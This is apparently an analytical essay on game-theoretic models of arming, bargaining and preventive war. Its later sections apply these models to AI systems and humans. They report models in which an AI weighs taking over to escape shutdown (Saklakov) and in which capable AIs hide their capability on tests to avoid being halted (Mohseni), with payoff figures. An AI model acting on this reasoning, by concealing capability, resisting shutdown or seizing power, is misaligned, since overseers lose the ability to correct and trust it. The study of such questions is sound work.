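Here $e$ without a subscript is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and $k$ measures decisiveness. Under this formula, a side that exerts no effort still has some chance of success. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, effort costs both the same, and $k$ is 0.04. The side that values the prize more exerts about 66 units of effort. The other does best by exerting none, which leaves it a 7 percent chance of winning. If the prize were worth 100 to both, neither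 would exert any effort and each would have an expected payoff of 50.

Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula fits an open battlefield where both sides are well informed, and the difference formula fits conflicts in which the losers have refuges and the winners get tired or distracted. Under the difference formula, extra effort also has the most effect when the two sides are equal. He considers this realistic for war, where going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more has an enormous effect. A weak agent that has somewhere to hide may do better by staying out of the race than by closing a small part of the gap.

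### The paradox of power

In the worked contest, effort was a greater burden for A than for its rival. An agent may instead fight as well as its rival but have fewer resources. Hirshleifer argued in 1991 that this is less of a handicap than it seems. In his model, each side divides its resources between production and conflict. Poorer sides rationally put a larger share into conflict and often gain ground on richer ones as a result, which he called the paradox of power.

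*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) uses a simple model of war in which two countries each put some of their resources into arms. Whatever they have left goes into a common pool, and the winner takes all of it. With a decisiveness of 1, each country puts an amount equal to a quarter of the two countries' combined resources into arms, however unequal they are, as long as each has that much.

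Suppose A starts with 60 and B with 140. Both spend 50 on arms, which is 83 percent of what A has and 36 percent of what B has. They are then equally likely to win the remaining 100, so each expects 50. B doesn't use its greater wealth to outspend A, because another unit of arms would shrink the pool they are contesting by the same amount whichever of them bought it.

A has gained relative to B, but it now expects 50, less than the 60 it started with. A much poorer agent can expect to end up with more than it started with. If A starts with 30 and B with 170, A puts everything into arms and expects about 47.

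Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008), in *The Paradox of Power*, add that the richer side increases its share only when conflict is decisive enough. In the example with 60 and 140, raising decisiveness to 4 leads A to put everything it has into arms. B puts in about 75, and A's expected share of the pool falls to 29 percent, slightly below the 30 percent of resources it started with. At a decisiveness of 6, A's share is 20 percent. B gains because it can put more into arms than A has in total, and at these levels of decisiveness a moderate lead in arms makes victory likely.

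*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the theory in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people, and the results supported the paradox. This is good evidence that people respond to the model's incentives when an experimenter sets them up, but weaker evidence about states or firms, whose leaders have to guess how decisive a conflict will be.

The paradox weakens the case for enhancement when conflict is indecisive, since a poor agent can largely keep up with a richer rival by shifting resources it already has into arms. Suppose an enhancement doubles the effectiveness of A's arms in the example with 60 and 140. A's share of the pool rises from 50 to 59 percent at a decisiveness of 1, and from 29 to 64 percent at a decisiveness of 4. But a larger gain in share can bring a smaller gain in income. At the higher decisiveness, the two sides put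 160 of their 200 units into arms after the enhancement, and A's expected income rises by 6.6, compared with 8.6 at the lower decisiveness.

This model also lets arming shrink the prize, which the worked contest fixed at 1. When decisiveness is 1, the two sides put half of their combined resources into arms regardless of how effectively each side fights, as long as neither runs short of resources. Evenly matched sides then waste no more than unequal ones, so the extra waste between equals in the worked contest is partly due to its fixed prize.

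### Arming for talks

Two rivals can waste resources on arms without ever fighting. Arms strengthen the threat each side brings to negotiations, so both may arm heavily and then settle. How heavily they arm depends on how much those threats affect the terms of the settlement.

Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, has a simple formula for this. A and B first choose how much to spend on arms and then always reach an agreement, in which A's share is

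$$t\,\frac{e_A}{e_A + e_B} + (1-t)\,\frac{1}{2}$$

In a settlement, $t$ is the weight given to each side's chance of winning a war. If effort costs both sides 1 per unit, each spends $t/4$ of the prize on arms and ends up with $1/2 - t/4$. If $t$ is 0, they divide the prize equally whatever arms they have, so neither buys any. If $t$ is 1, each spends 0.25 and nets 0.25, the same as equal sides got by fighting in the worked contest, so settling only makes the result certain.

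Nash's solution lies between the two. If war would destroy a fraction $d$ of the prize, $t$ equals $1-d$. When war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each side spends 0.20 on arms and nets 0.30. When it would destroy four fifths, each spends 0.05 and nets 0.45. The sides arm less for talks when war is more destructive because more of the prize is then surplus, which they split equally.

A lower $t$ helps both sides if they are equally strong, but the stronger side may object if they are not. With the original costs of 4 for A and 1 for B, reducing $t$ from 1 to 0.5 halves the waste, raises A's payoff from 0.04 to 0.27, and lowers B's from 0.64 to 0.57. Catching up with B is worth $0.21t$ to A, so halving $t$ also halves the most A should spend on enhancement.

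Schaller and Skaperdas show that expecting to settle also changes who invests. In their model with a four-to-one difference in the cost of fighting, the weaker side invests only 0.003 of the prize if it expects a fight. If both sides expect to split the surplus from settling evenly, each invests 0.08 of the prize, and the weaker side gets a fifth of it. Expecting a settlement makes it worthwhile for a weak agent to invest, as long as the stronger side doesn't choose to fight instead.

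### Division rules and norms against threats

Skaperdas's formula doesn't distinguish between the usual bargaining rules. When each side values the prize in proportion to its share, every rule that treats the two sides alike gives the same division. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, assume that the sides are contesting land and that each additional field adds less to a side's output than the one before. The rules then give different incentives to arm. They compare three:

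- Under split-the-surplus, both sides gain the same amount over what they would get from a fight.
- Under equal sacrifice, both sides give up the same amount compared with the best deal their rival would accept.
- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both sides move the same fraction of the way from the first of these payoffs to the second.

Identical sides each get half of the land, whichever rule they use. But they buy the most arms under split-the-surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice, so equal sacrifice leaves both better off. Under split-the-surplus, a better result in a fight directly increases a side's claim. Extra arms reduce the surplus for both sides, but only the side that buys them gets the larger claim. Under equal sacrifice, A's arms help A only by reducing the best deal B could hope for, and they also lower A's own best result because they leave A less labor for production.

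Anbarci and colleagues use this to explain why governments hypocritically condemn threats of force while nearly all of them maintain armies. If these condemnations help sustain a norm that threats should count for little in a settlement, they can reduce arming even though nobody disarms completely. The argument works best when the sides are similar. In the paper's numerical examples, there was sometimes no rule that was best for both sides, but only when they differed substantially.

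Garfinkel and Syropoulos add trade to the problem. In their model, war prevents trade, while countries that settle can exchange different goods that both find useful. Suppose the goods differ enough that a country is as well off with half of the contested resource and trade as with all of it and no trade. Their formulas then imply the following levels of arming for two identical countries.

| How they resolve the dispute | Share of its resources that each country puts into arms |
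|---|---|
| War | 1/2 |
| Split-the-surplus | 1/3 or 0 |
| Nash bargaining | 1/5 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0 |

If the gains from trade are at least this large, equal sacrifice always supports peace without arms. Each country's ideal division leaves its rival with enough to be a good trading partner, and arming cannot improve on that division. Split-the-surplus can also lead to no arming, but only when the gains from trade are in a middle range, and even then an armed equilibrium is also possible. If the gains are very large, only the armed equilibrium remains under that rule. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, since a stronger threat still gets a country a larger share. When the gains from trade are below the threshold for equal sacrifice to support peace, the countries arm under all three rules, but least under equal sacrifice.

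These models assume that the two sides cannot make an enforceable agreement not to arm. They also take the division rule as given, which is a large assumption when the sides are unequal. The models do not explain why A would keep to a rule that ignores its new weapons if it can gain by insisting that they count for more in the settlement. The benefit of a norm against threats is clearest where both sides already expect it to hold.

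### When A does not know its rival's costs

The worked contest assumes that each side knows what effort costs the other. A side that is wrong about this can invest at a loss. Suppose A spends 0.15 to lower its cost from 4 to 1, believing that B's cost is also 1. If B's cost is really 0.25, the reduction is worth less than 0.04 to A, and A loses about 0.11 on the investment.

Skaperdas notes that two sides with different histories may also hold different beliefs about who is stronger, and that explaining those beliefs to each other takes resources. If one or both overestimate their own strength, they may fight when they could have settled. An enhancement can make this worse if A knows how much it has improved and B does not.

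A might still want to keep its improvement secret if it intends to fight. If B does not realize that A's cost has fallen from 4 to 1, B will keep exerting 0.16 units of effort, and the enhancement is worth 0.32 to A instead of 0.21. But if A wants a better settlement, B has to know about the improvement, because B will not concede anything to a strength it doesn't believe A has.

### When enhancement also raises output

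So far, we have assumed that A's enhancement is useful only for fighting. Better tools, education or reasoning would also make A more productive. Whether this helps A depends on who gets what A produces.

In the model where the winner takes everything that both sides produce, A starts with 60 units of resources and B with 140, and decisiveness is 1. The table shows what each side expects if A doubles the effectiveness of its arms, its productivity or both.

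| What A doubles | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Effectiveness of arms | 59 | 41 |
| Productivity | 54 | 76 |
| Both | 65 | 65 |

If A only becomes more productive, B gets most of the benefit. A now gives up twice as much output for each unit it puts into arms, so it arms less, and B becomes more likely to win a larger pool. A does better by improving at both production and arms, but then B gains just as much as A. Of the three enhancements, only a purely military one hurts B.

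The results are different if A can keep what it produces and the two sides contest a separate prize worth 1. Suppose each starts with one unit of resources, which it can turn into one unit of output or one unit of effort. If A alone doubles its productivity, its output can rise by up to 1, but each unit of effort now means giving up two units of output. A's net payoff from the contest falls from 0.25 to 0.11 while B's rises to 0.44, but A is still much better off overall.

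If A doubles both its productivity and its effectiveness in the contest, each unit of effort takes half the resources, but those resources could now produce twice as much if used in production. The contest therefore goes exactly as before, and A gets its extra output without reducing B's payoff. This holds only if A cannot use the prize any better than before, as with a sum of money. If the prize is land and A can now grow twice as much on it, A will fight harder for it, and B's payoff from the contest falls from 0.25 to 0.11.

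## Why a rival may attack before the enhancement is complete

The contest models assume that A finishes enhancing itself before anyone bargains or fights. But building an army or training an AI system takes time, and B can often watch A do it. Economists and political scientists use the term "power shift" for a change over time in who would win a conflict. If B attacks now because it expects to be relatively weaker later, the attack is preventive.

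A might try to avoid an attack by promising to keep today's terms after it has grown stronger. B has little reason to believe this, because nothing will hold A to the promise once A can get more by breaking it. This is a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if both sides know exactly how strong each is and will become.

The idea goes back to Thucydides, whom Goldstein quotes as saying that Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. Goldstein also cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and scholars who argue that the First World War began because Germany wanted to stop Russia from gaining on it. Fearon uses the July crisis of 1914 to illustrate a different problem. German leaders dismissed Russia's warnings as bluster because Russia would have issued them whether or not it meant to fight. Both problems may have contributed to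 the war, but historical cases rarely show how much each one mattered.

### A two-period example

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and value them equally. The winner of a war today gets both prizes. As before, fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.2 and B's by 0.05, and A's chance of winning today is 0.2. If B attacks now, its expected payoff is 80 percent of the two prizes minus 0.05, or 1.55. A's is 20 percent of the two prizes minus 0.2, or 0.2.

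Suppose A is working on an enhancement that by tomorrow will raise its chance of winning. To placate B today, A can at most give up the whole of today's prize. Tomorrow the two will bargain again, and if they split the surplus evenly, A's share under the share formula will be its new chance of winning minus 0.075.

| A's chance of winning tomorrow | A's share tomorrow | Most B can get by waiting | What B gets by attacking now |
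|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 1.575 | 1.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.525 | 1.475 | 1.55 |

B tolerates A's enhancement to 0.5 but attacks to prevent enhancement to 0.6. The attack is bad for both sides, since they lose 0.25 that they could have shared. If A could commit to taking only 0.4 tomorrow, B would get up to 1.6 by waiting, and A would get twice what it expects from the war. But B knows that A will be able to bargain for 0.525 tomorrow.

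B's ability to attack also limits what A can gain from an enhancement that B sees coming. With two prizes to divide, B can get 1.55 by fighting, so no peaceful outcome can give A more than 0.45. Without any enhancement, an even split of the surplus would already give A 0.325, so the enhancement can add at most 0.125. A rise to 0.5 increases A's share tomorrow by 0.3, but A has to give up most of that increase through concessions today. If A overreaches and B attacks, A ends up 0.125 worse off than if it had stayed weak.

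### How large a shift is too large

The example assumes an even split tomorrow, but the limit on A's promises is more basic. Whatever the bargaining procedure, A will not accept less tomorrow than it could get by fighting. Write $p'$ for its chance of winning tomorrow. A can then credibly leave B at most 1 today and $1 - (p' - c_A)$ tomorrow. B attacks if fighting today is worth more than that:

$$2(1-p) - c_B > 2 - p' + c_A$$

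Rearranging gives

$$p' - 2p > c_A + c_B$$

The left side is the increase in what A can secure by fighting, from $2p - c_A$ today to $p' - c_A$ tomorrow, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. Powell shows more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the surplus can cover. He applies this result to coups, civil wars and wars between states. In each case, the sides cannot commit to future divisions, and either can use force to lock in a share.

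In the example, the condition implies that B is certain to attack if $p'$, A's chance of winning tomorrow, will be above 0.65. Below that, B's decision depends on how well A will bargain. With an even split tomorrow, B attacks if $p'$ will be above 0.525. If A will be able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the threshold falls to 0.4. Bargaining power helped A in a single negotiation, but here it makes B less willing to let A grow stronger.

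The outcome also depends on how long the prizes keep coming. With ten prizes instead of two and the same one-time costs of war, B attacks if A's chance is about to rise from 0.2 to anything above 0.25. Baliga and Sjöström prove a stronger result for a prize that arrives in every period forever. If the sides care enough about the future, B prefers war to any permanent increase in A's power, however small, because the costs of war are finite and waiting causes B a loss in every later period.

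In the version that Powell takes from Fearon, war instead destroys a fraction $d$ of the prize in every later period. If A's chance of winning will rise once, by $\Delta$, and the sides are very patient, B attacks when

$$\Delta(1-d) > d$$

If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a rise of more than 11 percentage points would lead B to attack. If it would destroy a fifth, the limit is 25 points, and if it would destroy half or more, B never attacks for this reason. Whether a small enhancement provokes an attack therefore depends heavily on whether the damage from war would last as long as the advantage from winning it.

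### Small steps and side payments

A may be able to avoid an attack by growing slowly. Suppose there are ten prizes and A wants to raise its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.55. If A does this by the second period, B can get at most 5.25 by waiting and 7.95 by attacking at once. If A's chance instead rises to 0.24, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36 and 0.44 over the next five periods and reaches 0.55 in the seventh, A can credibly leave B up to 8.0, and B does best to wait in every period.

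Slow growth works because A can keep making concessions to B along the way, and because fewer prizes are left by the time A is strong. For the same reasons, A gains little from it. In the example, A gives up all of the first six prizes and ends up with a total of 2.0, compared with the 1.8 it would have got by staying weak and accepting the worst deal it prefers to war.

Each step also has to be small. If A stayed at 0.2 until the sixth period and then jumped to 0.55, B would attack just before the jump. Goldstein notes that Fearon later reached a similar conclusion, that rational sides could often bargain their way through a continuous power shift but that a sudden one was more dangerous.

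Concessions can themselves shift power. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so gave them the means to come back. In a version of their example, A wins a war with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the prize, and war costs each side 0.1. If A holds a tenth of the prize, it prefers war to the status quo. B could offer more, but because every concession makes A stronger, A would prefer war until it held two thirds. B would then have only a third, which is less than the 0.36 it expects from fighting now, so it fights. B can avoid the war by handing over the prize in small slices, if A agrees to stay peaceful for one period in return for each. This fails if some slice causes a large jump in power, as a mountain pass or a missile site might.

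A may also be able to pay B with something other than the prize. In the two-period example, if A's chance will rise to 0.6, B would need another 0.075 to be willing to wait. A gains 0.325 by avoiding the attack, so it would pay this if it had savings. Otherwise it would have to borrow, but Baliga and Sjöström point out that a lender faces the same problem as B, because A cannot credibly promise to repay. The payment needed also grows quickly with the stakes. In the ten-prize example, if A's chance will jump to 0.55, B would need another 2.7 prizes, more than a weak agent is likely to have saved.

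### Enhancing in secret

If B would attack because it sees the enhancement coming, A might hide it, but B won't make concessions to strength it doesn't know about. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately, partly because Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its own army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder, so Japan attacked.

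Secrecy can also lead B to attack when A hasn't enhanced itself. In the two-period example, suppose A can secretly spend 0.1 to raise its chance of winning to 0.6 by tomorrow. B can't tell whether A has done so. It can attack today or accept the terms it would agree with an A that stays weak. Accepting gives B 1.675 over the two periods if A does stay weak, but only 1.275 if A has enhanced itself. B should therefore attack if it thinks the chance of a secret enhancement is above about 31 percent.

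A can't reassure B just by leaving itself unenhanced. If B were sure that A was staying weak, B would not attack, and A would gain 0.3 by secretly enhancing itself (an extra 0.4 of tomorrow's prize, less the 0.1 it spends). If B were sure to attack, A would not waste the 0.1. In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably, with A enhancing itself 31 percent of the time and B attacking 75 percent of the time. In more than two thirds of those attacks, A has not enhanced itself. On average, A gets 0.23, compared with the 0.325 it would get if it could prove that it was staying weak. Reducing the 0.1 that enhancement requires makes matters worse, because B has to attack more often to keep A from enhancing every time.

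Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori developed this argument in 2008. As Baliga and Sjöström explain it, if the sides never fought, neither would have a reason to buy weapons that the other couldn't see. But once both were unarmed, either might gain by secretly arming and attacking, so peace is not an equilibrium. Each side has a reason to be unpredictable, which leaves both uncertain about the other's strength.

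This result does not require hidden arms. Baliga and Sjöström give a simple example in which two sides choose their arms at the same time and cannot bargain, and one side can defeat the other only if it has a high level of arms and the other has a low level. If both expect peace, a high level is unnecessary, and if neither side has a high level, a middle level is more than either needs for defense. Both therefore choose the low level, which gives each a reason to choose the high level and attack. Baliga and Sjöström attribute similar reasoning to a 2009 model by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli.

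Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) studied a rising side that can invest in a new weapon repeatedly, while its rival sees only an unreliable sign of each investment. Baliga and Sjöström explain why patience may not help, even though the rival could reward restraint with generous terms year after year. The investment costs the same however patient the rising side is, but a permanent gain in power is worth more to a patient side, so a very patient one has a very strong reason to cheat. These models leave out that B may be able to build up its own strength, which might make the power shift small enough to avoid a preventive war.

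Uncertainty can also keep the peace. In an earlier model by Baliga and Sjöström, a weak side refuses inspections whether or not it is armed, so a greedy rival can't be sure that attacking is safe. They suggest that Saddam Hussein may have had this in mind when he hid his lack of weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s. This only works if the rival is mainly deterred by strength, because a rival that mainly fears the weapons has more reason to attack when it can't rule them out.

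### Enhancing quickly or striking first

A fast enhancement is dangerous because it shifts a lot of power quickly, but it also gives B less time to notice and respond. In the secret version of the example, suppose B leaves A alone unless it discovers the enhancement in time to attack. A should then go ahead if the chance of discovery is below 57 percent. B can work this out too, so it has reason to attack at the first sign of a fast project, when the evidence is weakest. Speed reliably helps A only if B cannot act before A finishes.

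A may also attack first. A rising side usually does better to wait, since it will be stronger tomorrow, but waiting is no use if B is about to attack. Fearon shows when an advantage to the attacker makes peace unstable. Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and $p_s$ its chance if B does. No peaceful division will hold if

$$p_f - p_s > c_A + c_B$$

Suppose A would win 35 percent of the wars it starts and 5 percent of the wars B starts. With the usual costs, A would attack unless it got at least 0.15 of the prize, but B would not let it have more than 0.10, so peace fails. A secret enhancement can widen this gap if it works best as a surprise.

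### Goldstein's case for AI and humans

Goldstein argues that wars between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power would be unusually likely. He thinks rapid power shifts and disagreements about who would win would make such a war more likely to start, and a lack of natural limits would make it more likely to escalate.

Humans and AI systems would have trouble estimating who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. Nobody has fought a war of this kind. Biological weapons might not affect an AI, and the fighting might be over computer networks instead of land. Goldstein recognizes that both sides could be uncertain about the odds without disagreeing about them. He expects disagreement because the two may analyze evidence differently, either may bluff, and many people may refuse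 to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent.

He gives three reasons to expect power shifts. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. And AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems, with each advance speeding up the next. The last two are more worrying because the general condition depends on how much power shifts before the declining side can respond.

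The evidence for sudden shifts in power is weaker than Goldstein's argument requires. He cites models that suddenly became able to do certain benchmark tasks, but he also says that we can learn little about the odds in a war from benchmark scores. A sudden gain on a test may therefore correspond to a gradual change in power, or to none. Faster AI research would matter more, though new abilities may still take time to produce factories, money or weapons.

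The first two causes can also work against each other. Humans who wrongly think that AI systems will never be able to fight have no reason to launch a preventive attack. They are more likely to refuse concessions until an AI attacks them. Humans can act preventively only if they recognize the threat early, which requires some accurate information about AI capabilities.

Goldstein's third concern is that humans and AI systems would lack focal points, the conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to respect. Human enemies can spare each other's civilians or stop at a river. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and the data centers it runs on may be inside human cities. This would make it hard for either side to reciprocate restraint, and they could end up in a total war like the one in his example in the first section. A lack of focal points would make a war worse but not clearly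 more likely, because if both sides expect a war to be that destructive, the bargaining surplus is larger and they should tolerate larger power shifts before fighting.

Goldstein thinks some of the most important disputes would be over power itself. An AI gains power if humans let it improve itself and loses power if it accepts an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement allows a limited power shift. But B accepted a limited shift in the two-period example. For a similar compromise to work here, humans would need some way to check that the AI had stopped at the limit.

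In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models an AI that earns a constant reward in each period until humans shut it down. The AI can also take over at a one-time cost, after which it is safe from shutdown. Suppose that humans shut it down with a probability of 1 percent per period and that the AI values each period's reward at 99 percent of the one before. Cooperating is then worth about 50 periods of reward, and taking over is worth 99 minus the cost. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, humans who understand this should shut it down first, so there is no stable peace.

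This depends on Saklakov's assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, even an attempt with no other downside would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 51 percent chance of success. An AI that is still weak would do better to wait, which again gives humans a reason to act early.

### Halting an AI, and why it would hide

Humans who fear a more capable AI may be able to stop its development without going to war. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans choose after the first period whether to keep the current AI on its current terms or let it become more capable and independent and then bargain again. They halt development if the later terms would be worse for them. They are more likely to halt it the more independent the AI would be, the more bargaining power it would have, and the more humans would lose in a conflict.

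Halting the enhancement can leave both sides worse off. A more capable AI might produce enough to give humans more than they have now and still keep more for itself. If the AI could commit to such terms in advance, humans would let it continue. Mohseni warns that the commitment has to bind an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it.

An AI that cares about humans can also avoid a halt, but only if it cares a great deal. In one of his numerical examples, Mohseni assumes a fiftyfold rise in capability between the periods and varies the AI's later independence and bargaining power.

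| Weight the AI puts on human welfare | Cases in which humans halt although both sides could gain by continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

A moderately caring AI does worse than an uncaring one because it treats humans so well in the first period that they have more to lose by moving on from it. As with the other results on alignment, the exact weights depend on the units used to measure the two sides' welfare.

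Halting is much more attractive for humans than a preventive attack, because they keep everything they had in the first period. They should therefore be willing to halt an AI over a power shift too small to justify a war. But the model treats humans as a single party that can halt all development. A company or country that stops alone may lose its position, and its first-period terms, to one that continues.

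Humans also need to know when to halt the AI, which gives it a reason to mislead them. Mohseni considers an AI that may or may not be highly capable and may or may not be aligned. Humans test its capability, but a capable AI can sacrifice something to appear weak, and the test detects this with some probability. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, because they can't tell which ones are aligned. Then every capable AI hides its capability, whatever its goals, provided that capable AIs are not too common and hiding requires a small enough sacrifice.

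For example, suppose humans gain 1 from continuing with a weak AI or an aligned capable one and lose 5 from continuing with a misaligned capable one. If a quarter of capable AIs are misaligned, humans lose 0.5 on average by continuing with a capable AI, so they halt any they detect. Suppose also that an AI gains 1 from continuing and loses 0.1 by hiding its capability, and that the test catches half of those that hide. A misaligned AI then gets 0.4 on average by hiding and nothing by being open. An aligned AI has at least as much reason to hide, since it knows humans would benefit if it continued. A test would have to catch more than 90 percent of hidden capability to discourage even the misaligned AI.

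If humans catch an AI hiding its capability, they therefore can't infer that it is misaligned. But this conclusion relies on a narrow idea of alignment, in which Mohseni's aligned AI values human welfare and its own continuation, and is willing to deceive people for their own good. An AI that also valued honesty, or wanted humans to decide for themselves whether to halt it, might be open about its capability, in which case concealment would be a warning sign. Mohseni notes that researchers have made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, but this shows only that the models can hide abilities, not that they have a strategic reason to.

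Hidden capability also brings back the problem of secret arming. A poor test result no longer reassures humans much, because weak AIs and most capable ones get the same result. If humans think capable AIs are common enough, they will be unwilling to continue with an AI that appears weak. In Mohseni's model, no equilibrium then exists in which both sides act predictably.

### When humans are the ones enhancing themselves

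Goldstein and Mohseni both treat AI as the rising side, but the same reasoning applies if humans try to catch up with a stronger AI. If humans are A and the AI is B in the two-period example, the AI would attack before humans completed an enhancement that raised their chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.6.

But a power shift is a change in relative strength, and the AI may be improving too. Suppose the humans' chance of winning would fall to 0.1 by tomorrow without the enhancement and stay at 0.2 with it. The AI would then have no reason to attack preventively, because it is not getting weaker. It would still prefer that the humans not enhance themselves, because it would lose an expected 0.1 of tomorrow's prize if they did. It would stop the enhancement if it could do so at a smaller loss, for example by cutting off the computers or supplies the enhancement requires. It would then be in the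 same position as Mohseni's humans, who can halt a rival with little loss to themselves.

A preventive war is more likely if the AI's own progress has stalled, perhaps because it has run out of computing power or accepted a limit, while humans keep improving. It is also more likely if humans can do little damage in return. Suppose humans have a 0.01 chance of winning and the two sides' combined losses from a war would be 0.01. The general condition implies that the AI would attack to prevent any enhancement that would raise the humans' chance above 0.03, so even a small visible gain could provoke a war. If the AI still depended on human work, however, it would lose much more from a war and could tolerate much more enhancement.

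### Sabotage as deterrence

An agent can attack a rival's enhancement without starting a full war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any such attempt. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on model training to physical attacks on data centers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argue that states are already in something like this situation.

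The two-period example shows why such a threat could be believable. Suppose B can give up 0.05 to sabotage A's enhancement and keep A's chance of winning at 0.2. B then gets 1.625, compared with 1.575 from tolerating a rise to 0.5 and 1.55 from going to war. B would therefore sabotage an enhancement that it would not go to war over. If A expects this, it has no reason to begin enhancing itself.

Sabotage works less well if B can't see what A is doing. With losses from sabotage this low, B would sabotage A whenever it thought there was more than a 12.5 percent chance of a secret enhancement to 0.6, compared with 31 percent for war. Being able to attack with smaller losses therefore makes attacks on innocent projects more common. It also gives even harmless projects a reason to move underground or spread across many sites, which makes later suspicions harder to check.

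Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, disputed the comparison with nuclear deterrence in a 2025 commentary. A state whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can retaliate after being hit, so it doesn't need to act on suspicion. A saboteur, however, has to act before the rival's project succeeds, and may not know how close that is. If it waits for clear evidence, it may be too late.

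The proposal also depends on how A responds to sabotage. If A's retaliation raises the cost of sabotage to B above 0.1, B would again do better to tolerate an enhancement to 0.5 than to sabotage it. If the cost exceeds 0.125, B would rather go to war at once over an enhancement to 0.6 than sabotage it. Sabotage is thus a substitute for preventive war only if both sides expect the conflict to go no further, and states have little experience of how far a rival would escalate after an attack on a data center.

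## Whether equal strength makes conflict less likely

Suppose A gets through the dangerous period of catching up and becomes as strong as B. Scholars of international politics have long disagreed about whether equal strength makes war less likely.

Balance-of-power theorists such as Hans Morgenthau and Arnold Wolfers think equal strength makes conflict less likely, because both sides have to limit their demands when neither is much stronger. Other theorists think peace is safer when one side is clearly superior. A. F. K. Organski, the best known of them, argued that the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting, while the weaker side would be foolish to fight. According to his power transition theory, war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order becomes about as strong as the state that dominates it. On this view, A's risk of conflict is highest when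 A and its rival are about equally strong.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, points out that each school emphasizes one of two opposing effects. If one side becomes stronger, the other is more likely to accept any particular demand, which favors peace. But the stronger side will also demand more, and the other may resist the larger demand. Powell built a bargaining model to find the net effect.

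### When power matches benefits

In the model, A and B hold shares of a territory, $q$ for A and $1-q$ for B. They take turns proposing a new division, and either can respond to a proposal by attacking. Powell calls a side dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep what it has, which for A means $p - c_A > q$. Because fighting is costly, at most one side can be dissatisfied. If neither is, neither can credibly threaten war, so the division stays the same.

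If A is dissatisfied and B knows what fighting would cost A, B concedes just enough to prevent a war. War occurs only if B is unsure of A's cost, because B may then risk an offer that turns out to be too small. Suppose B thinks A's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If B offers a share $x$, A attacks if its cost is less than $p - x$, so $p - x$ is also the chance of an attack. B's expected payoff is

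$$(p-x)(1-p-c_B) + (1-p+x)(1-x)$$

This is largest when $x = p - (1-c_B)/2$. If that is less than $q$, B offers no concession, since A can always refuse a smaller share and keep $q$. Powell assumes that B's cost is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and averages over it. If $g$ is the gap between power and benefits, $|p-q|$, the chance of war is $g - g^2$ when $g$ is at most one half and 25 percent when it is larger.

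| | A wins with probability 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds 0.2 of the territory** | 0% | 21% | 25% |
| **A holds 0.5** | 21% | 0% | 21% |
| **A holds 0.8** | 25% | 21% | 0% |

War is least likely when each side's share of the benefits matches its share of the power. Equal strength therefore brings peace only if the two sides already hold about equal shares. If one side holds a fifth of the territory and raises its chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent, the chance of war rises from zero to 21 percent.

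A higher chance of war isn't necessarily bad for A. In this example, A decides whether to attack, and it attacks only when it expects more from war than from B's offer. It can also keep its original fifth. Leaving aside what A gave up to enhance itself, it is better off on average than when it was weak, and B bears the loss. If A instead starts with half of the territory and a 0.2 chance of winning, B is the dissatisfied side, and A removes B's reason to attack by catching up.

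The percentages depend on the range of possible costs. If neither side's cost can exceed 0.2, the same calculation gives a 25 percent chance of war once the gap reaches 0.1. But if each side's cost is certain to be at least 0.1, a gap smaller than 0.1 never leads to war. Powell shows that the chance of war is zero when power and benefits match, whatever the two sides believe about each other's costs, as long as neither likes risk for its own sake.

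This result depends on A being able to refuse an offer and keep what it has. In 1992, Fearon analyzed a model in which one side makes a single demand that becomes the new status quo unless the other goes to war, as when an army seizes a province. He found that the distribution of power had no effect on the chance of war. This is because, in Powell's calculation, A's original share no longer limits B's demand if B can take back part of what A holds. With costs of up to 0.2, the chance of war is then 25 percent for any $p$ of at least 0.1, even if power and benefits match.

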